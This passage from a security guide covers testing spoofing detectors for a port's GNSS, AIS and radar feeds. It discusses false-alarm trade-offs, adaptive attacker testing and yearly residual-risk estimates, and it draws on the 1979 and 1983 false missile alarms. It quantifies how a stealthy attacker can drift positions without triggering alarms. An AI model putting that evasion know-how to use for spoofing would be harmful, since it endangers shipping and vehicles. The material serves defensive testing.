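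The US warning system uses satellites that detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars that track the missile. In 1979, neither had reported an attack, but false data entered at the computer that collected their reports, which then displayed a convincing picture of one. The staff exposed the error by contacting the radar sites. If they could have seen both sensors' reports only through that computer, having two kinds of sensor would not have protected them, so the second source needs its own path to the person who decides.

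On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five missiles on their way from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars later detected no missiles. The usual explanation is that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds, which radar would not mistake for a missile. Petrov had to decide before the radars could have detected anything, so a rule that requires confirmation from a second kind of sensor works only if the decision can wait for that confirmation.

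Even here, repeated false alarms affected people. After the 1979 incident, Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him.

Cutting a tanker's anchor chain is one of the port's few irreversible acts, so it would require two independent kinds of evidence that the ship was dragging its anchor. AIS and everything derived from it would count as one. Radar would count as the second, provided the controller can read it without going through the software that raised the alarm. An attacker who jams the radar can then prevent the port from cutting the chain at all, and the port has to accept that risk to avoid cutting it on a false signal.

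## Testing the defences and estimating the risk that remains

The port's thresholds, including its rule for cutting an anchor chain, depend on estimates of how often each check misses a false reading. Tests can replace some of those estimates with measurements, provided the measurements are still relevant when the attacker knows the checks.

### What to measure

The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. It means little without the false alarm rate, because a check that always raised an alarm would detect every attack. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares five models for detecting gradual GNSS spoofing. On one dataset, the proposed model missed 2.7 per cent of the attack samples and raised false alarms on 3.2 per cent of the normal ones. A temporal convolutional network, a standard kind of model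 for data recorded over time, missed 1.7 per cent but raised false alarms on 6.8 per cent. These figures don't show which model is better, because raising the network's alarm threshold would reduce its false alarms but increase its misses. Testers should set every detector to the same false alarm rate before comparing detection rates.

Many papers emphasise the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The score depends on how common attacks are in the test data. The published rates imply that nearly two thirds of the samples in that dataset were attacks, and 98 per cent of the proposed model's alarms were correct. If one sample in 1,000 were an attack, only about 3 per cent of the model's alarms would be correct.

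Time to detection matters when the system acts quickly. In *GPS-IDS* (2024), a study of spoofing detection for self-driving vehicles, the fastest model detected an attack after 10 seconds, about 56.5 per cent sooner than a check based on a Kalman filter, which implies that the filter took about 23 seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers about 140 m in 10 seconds and 320 m in 23. Testers should start the clock at the first false reading and report missed attacks next to the average detection time, because the average includes only the attacks that were easy enough to detect.

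The third measurement is the largest error an attacker can cause without triggering an alarm. It comes from *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016). The researchers found that many published detection methods do not limit the damage from an attacker who stays hidden by adding a little false information at each step. Their poster, *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, plots the largest undetected error against the average time between false alarms. An operator can decide how many false alarms the staff can handle and read off the largest error that could still go undetected. They tested their methods in simulations, on test plants and on real control systems.

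The anchored tanker illustrates the measurement. Its filter moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards each reading, and the residuals have a standard deviation of about 7.6 m. Suppose the software has no gate and either raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds 3.06 standard deviations or uses the cumulative-sum test with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Each test gives a false alarm about once every 900 readings. The attacker knows which test is in use, controls every reading and adds no noise to them.

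| | Single-reading test | Cumulative-sum test |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm after a sudden 80 m jump | At the first false reading | At the first false reading |
| Steady shift possible without an alarm | 4.7 m per reading | 0.8 m per reading |
| Largest undetected error after 50 readings | About 230 m | About 46 m |

The last figure for the cumulative-sum test is 0.2 × 7.6 × (5 + 0.5 × 50), because the attacker can use up the limit h = 5 once and the allowance k = 0.5 at each of the 50 readings.

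The two tests detect sudden jumps at the same rate. That rate is an average over attacks the testers chose, and someone who knows the checks will choose a different one. The largest undetected error assumes the attacker makes the best choice, so it is the most useful measure of the risk from an informed attacker. Neither test is enough by itself, because this error keeps growing unless a genuine second source, such as the port's radar, limits it. With a reading every ten seconds, the error would reach 135 m after about 5 minutes under the first test and 28 minutes under the second.

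Testers can calculate the largest undetected error for a simple filter from its formulas. With a learned detector, they usually have to search for that error, and the worst attack they find gives only a lower bound on it.

### The order of the tests

Testers should start with the tests that take the least work. They can run all four tests below on a copy of the port's software, and should repeat the earlier ones after every repair.

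The port can replay recorded attacks, such as the two temperature jumps from Paris or the false ship tracks from the Gulf. It should also replay data from ordinary months that include real squalls, to count false alarms. Records of real faults help too, because a detector may mistake a broken part for an attack. *UAV-SEAD* (2026) notes that most earlier drone datasets consist of simulated data with added faults. It provides 1,396 logs of real flights, over 52 hours in all, with anomalies that nobody edited into the data. Passing this test shows only that the defences would now stop the recorded attacks.

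Testers inject faults into one feed, varying the size and speed of the error until they find where detection begins. For the wind gauge, they might add 5, 10 and 20 knots to the reading, let it drift by a knot an hour, freeze it, and delay it by ten minutes. They should do this when the true wind is just below the limit for closing the harbour, because a small error can then change the decision.

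**Testers should falsify all feeds that share a supplier at the same time.** At the port, they would shift the AIS positions, the tracking website and the arrival notices together, and then the radar's clock as well. This shows whether the comparison still works when a common cause affects several sources. Testers should also falsify any sensor that a check relies on. Drones, for instance, often check GPS against their motion sensors, but this check fails if somebody falsifies both. In *SOUNDBOOST*, Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore look for attacks in the sound a drone makes.

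**Testers should know the checks and adapt their attacks to them.** They get the documentation and the limits, see which attempts raised alarms, and try again. When Walter and colleagues attacked their own design this way, they found that a false AIS message placed over a buoy could deceive basic fusion, so they strengthened the system. The shadow check for lidar in shared vehicle data also looked much better before its testers adapted to it.

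Adding a second detector calls for another round of testing. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) studies a second detector meant to catch attacks built to evade a plant's main one. It uses TimesFM, a Google model that forecasts a series of readings without training on the plant's own data. TimesFM forecasts each sensor separately, so testers should try readings that are plausible individually but inconsistent with each other. They should also attack the forecasting model directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examine the vulnerability of such models to attack in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*

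Testers should report how much they knew and how long they worked on this last test. "Two testers found no successful attack in ten days" is more useful to a reader than "the system resisted expert attack", which could refer to a single afternoon of testing.

### Simulation, recordings and field trials

A simulation can run thousands of attacks, including ones too dangerous to try live, but the programmer decides how noisy the sensors are and how precisely the attacker controls them. IEEE DataPort's *uav communication* page describes a drone dataset with both simulated and live attacks. It calls the simulated part "not the most accurate" and recommends the live data.

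Recordings contain real noise, but the system's decisions cannot change what happens in them. If a falsified feed shifts the estimated position of a car in a recorded drive, testers have to calculate how the car would have responded. A field trial includes the responses of the vehicle and its crew. The University of Texas laboratory behind the yacht demonstration reports that its signals took the *White Rose of Drachs* a mile off course and, in another trial, made an $80,000 drone fall to the ground (RNL, 2026). Such trials are expensive, need official permission to transmit, and produce few results from which to calculate a rate.

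Results can change substantially between these settings. In the study of half-metre shifts in shared vehicle data, the attack caused far fewer predicted near-collisions in recordings from real vehicles than in simulated data, but the defence also caught a smaller share of the attacks. The simulation therefore overstated both the danger and the protection, so an operator who assumed only that the attack would do less harm in reality would still have overestimated the defence.

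Walter and colleagues held trials at sea because earlier work had found that attacks often behave differently outside the laboratory. Such trials are still unusual. Khan, Islam and Hasan list limited real-world testing and short evaluations among the main gaps in research on attacks against self-driving cars.

### Detecting spoofing from a drone's movement

*Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes a study from East Texas A&M University that Iyanuoluwa Alegbeleye, Jinoh Kim and two colleagues are to present at WATCH 2026, a workshop on data analysis and cybersecurity. The study used a public dataset of recordings from 96 real flights, 42 of them normal and 54 under deliberate spoofing. Some attacks gave the drone a single false location, and others gave it coordinates that changed over time.

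The detector classifies short stretches of flight as normal or abnormal without GPS data, using the drone's speed, direction and elapsed time, much as in dead reckoning. The team compared eight models, and the best had already been trained on large collections of other time-series data. One of these, Chronos, scored 97.5 per cent from only ten consecutive readings. Harrison's description of the measure fits the F1 score.

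The team set aside 22 whole flights for testing. If they had split the data by stretch instead, the score could have been misleadingly high. Suppose each stretch has ten readings and starts one reading after the previous stretch, so that neighbours share nine readings. If the testers picked 23 per cent of the stretches at random, the same share as 22 flights out of 96, about 95 per cent of the test stretches would have an immediate neighbour in the training data. Even stretches from the same flight that don't overlap share the same wind, drone and route. A model could learn to identify each flight and whether it was spoofed, which would be useless on a new flight.

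Splitting the training and test data by flight still makes the test easier than a new drone, place or type of attack would. Testers can check those harder cases by keeping every flight of one drone, or every attack of one type, out of the training data.

Harrison's account gives no false alarm rate, and a high F1 score does not rule out a troublesome one. Suppose the detector catches 97.5 per cent of spoofed stretches, 97.5 per cent of its alarms are correct, and stretches are spoofed in the same proportion as flights. It would raise false alarms on about 3.2 per cent of normal stretches. With one reading a second and no overlap, that is about 12 false alarms an hour. *Trajectory-Driven Intelligent System for UAV Location Integrity Checks* (Shin, 2025), an earlier thesis supervised by Kim, reports false positives below 1 per cent for a similar method, which could still mean three or four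 an hour at the same reading rate. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce the number but delay detection.

The test set is also small, at 22 flights. Even if the detector had judged all of them correctly, its true error rate per flight could be as high as one in eight, at 95 per cent confidence. The study is good evidence that a drone's movement alone shows signs of these attacks. It doesn't show how far off course an attacker who knew the method could steer a drone, and the team has not yet run the checks during flight.

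### A yearly estimate

Test results become an estimate of residual risk when the port combines them with the number of attacks it expects:

wrong actions a year = attempts × share that pass the feed checks × share of those that defeat the comparison × share of those that lead to action

With illustrative figures:

4 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1

That is one wrong action every ten years on average. Now suppose the port discovers that its sources share a supplier, and the share of attacks that defeat the comparison is really 0.6:

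4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6

The average is now one wrong action every 20 months, although neither the attackers nor the individual checks have changed. If wrong actions occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given year rises from about 10 to about 45 per cent.

Each share must be calculated only from the attacks that got through the previous step. An attack that passes the feed checks is probably better made than most, so testing the cross-source comparison on all attacks would overstate how well it works.

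The estimate also leaves out the harm from attacks that the checks stop. In the first calculation, the feed checks stop two attempts a year and the comparison stops another 1.8. Each could put the port into its degraded mode, which would be a success for an attacker who wanted a stoppage.

### Why the attack frequency is a guess

Tests can supply the three shares but not the figure of four attempts a year. Successful spoofing leaves few records because "everything still appears to move as you expect", as ORNL's Austin Albright says in Help Net Security's *Researchers develop tool to expose GPS signal spoofing in transit networks* (2026). A log of known attacks therefore contains mostly those that failed or were exposed later.

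A clean record is also weak evidence. Even if the port would have noticed every attack and conditions stayed the same, ten years without an attack are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3 a year. Conditions can change abruptly, as they did for airlines when spoofing surged between 2023 and 2024. Attackers also respond to rewards. The second temperature jump in Paris came nine days after the first, which had already paid out.

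The port should therefore report a range for each figure:

| | Estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 4 | 1 to 20 | Judgement |
| Pass the feed checks | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 | Replay and single-feed tests |
| Also defeat the comparison | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.6 | Shared-supplier tests |
| Lead to action | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Thresholds and past decisions |

Multiplying all the lowest figures gives 0.005 wrong actions a year, and multiplying all the highest gives 6.7. The four guesses are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. If their errors are unrelated, combining the ranges on a logarithmic scale gives about 0.02 to 1.4. This range may be too narrow, because a skilled attacker would raise the last three figures at the same time.

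The first and third ranges in the table are by far the widest, so more work would help there. The port can narrow the third by tracing its suppliers and repeating the tests. For the first, the number of attempts, it can at least avoid relying on one person's opinion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues had two experts draw each attack graph separately, then compare their versions and resolve the differences. The port could have two people estimate the number of attempts in the same way and keep both original figures on record.

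### What a residual-risk statement should contain

The person who accepts the remaining risk needs more than the final number. Here is a statement for the port's tug scheduler, with invented entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision covered | Sending a tug to a waiting ship, software version 7 |
| Attacker assumed | Knows the checks; can falsify GNSS signals and emails; cannot reach the radar |
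| Wrong actions a year | 0.1 if the radar is independent of GNSS, 0.6 if not; range 0.02 to 1.4 |
| Consequence | A tug is away from its post for about an hour |
| Largest undetected error | 46 m after 50 readings, with a false alarm every 900 readings |
| Interruptions | The checks stop about four attempts a year, and each may halt scheduling |
| Tests done | All four, on a copy of the software; two testers for ten days |
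| Not tested | Radar clock during a long GNSS outage; any live signal |
| Accepted by | Harbour master, 1 March |
| Next review | Within a year, or after any new supplier, software update or known attack |

The port should write a separate statement for closing the harbour because the threshold and the harm are different, even though the feeds are the same. It should also keep the two figures for wrong actions separate. If the port thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the radar depended on GNSS, the average would be 0.25 wrong actions a year. That figure would be wrong whether or not the radar depended on GNSS, and it would hide the fact that somebody could find out by inspecting the radar's clock.

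Some changes that call for a review happen outside the port. For example, a supplier may start buying data from a company that already provides another of the port's feeds. Contracts should therefore require suppliers to tell the port when their own sources change.
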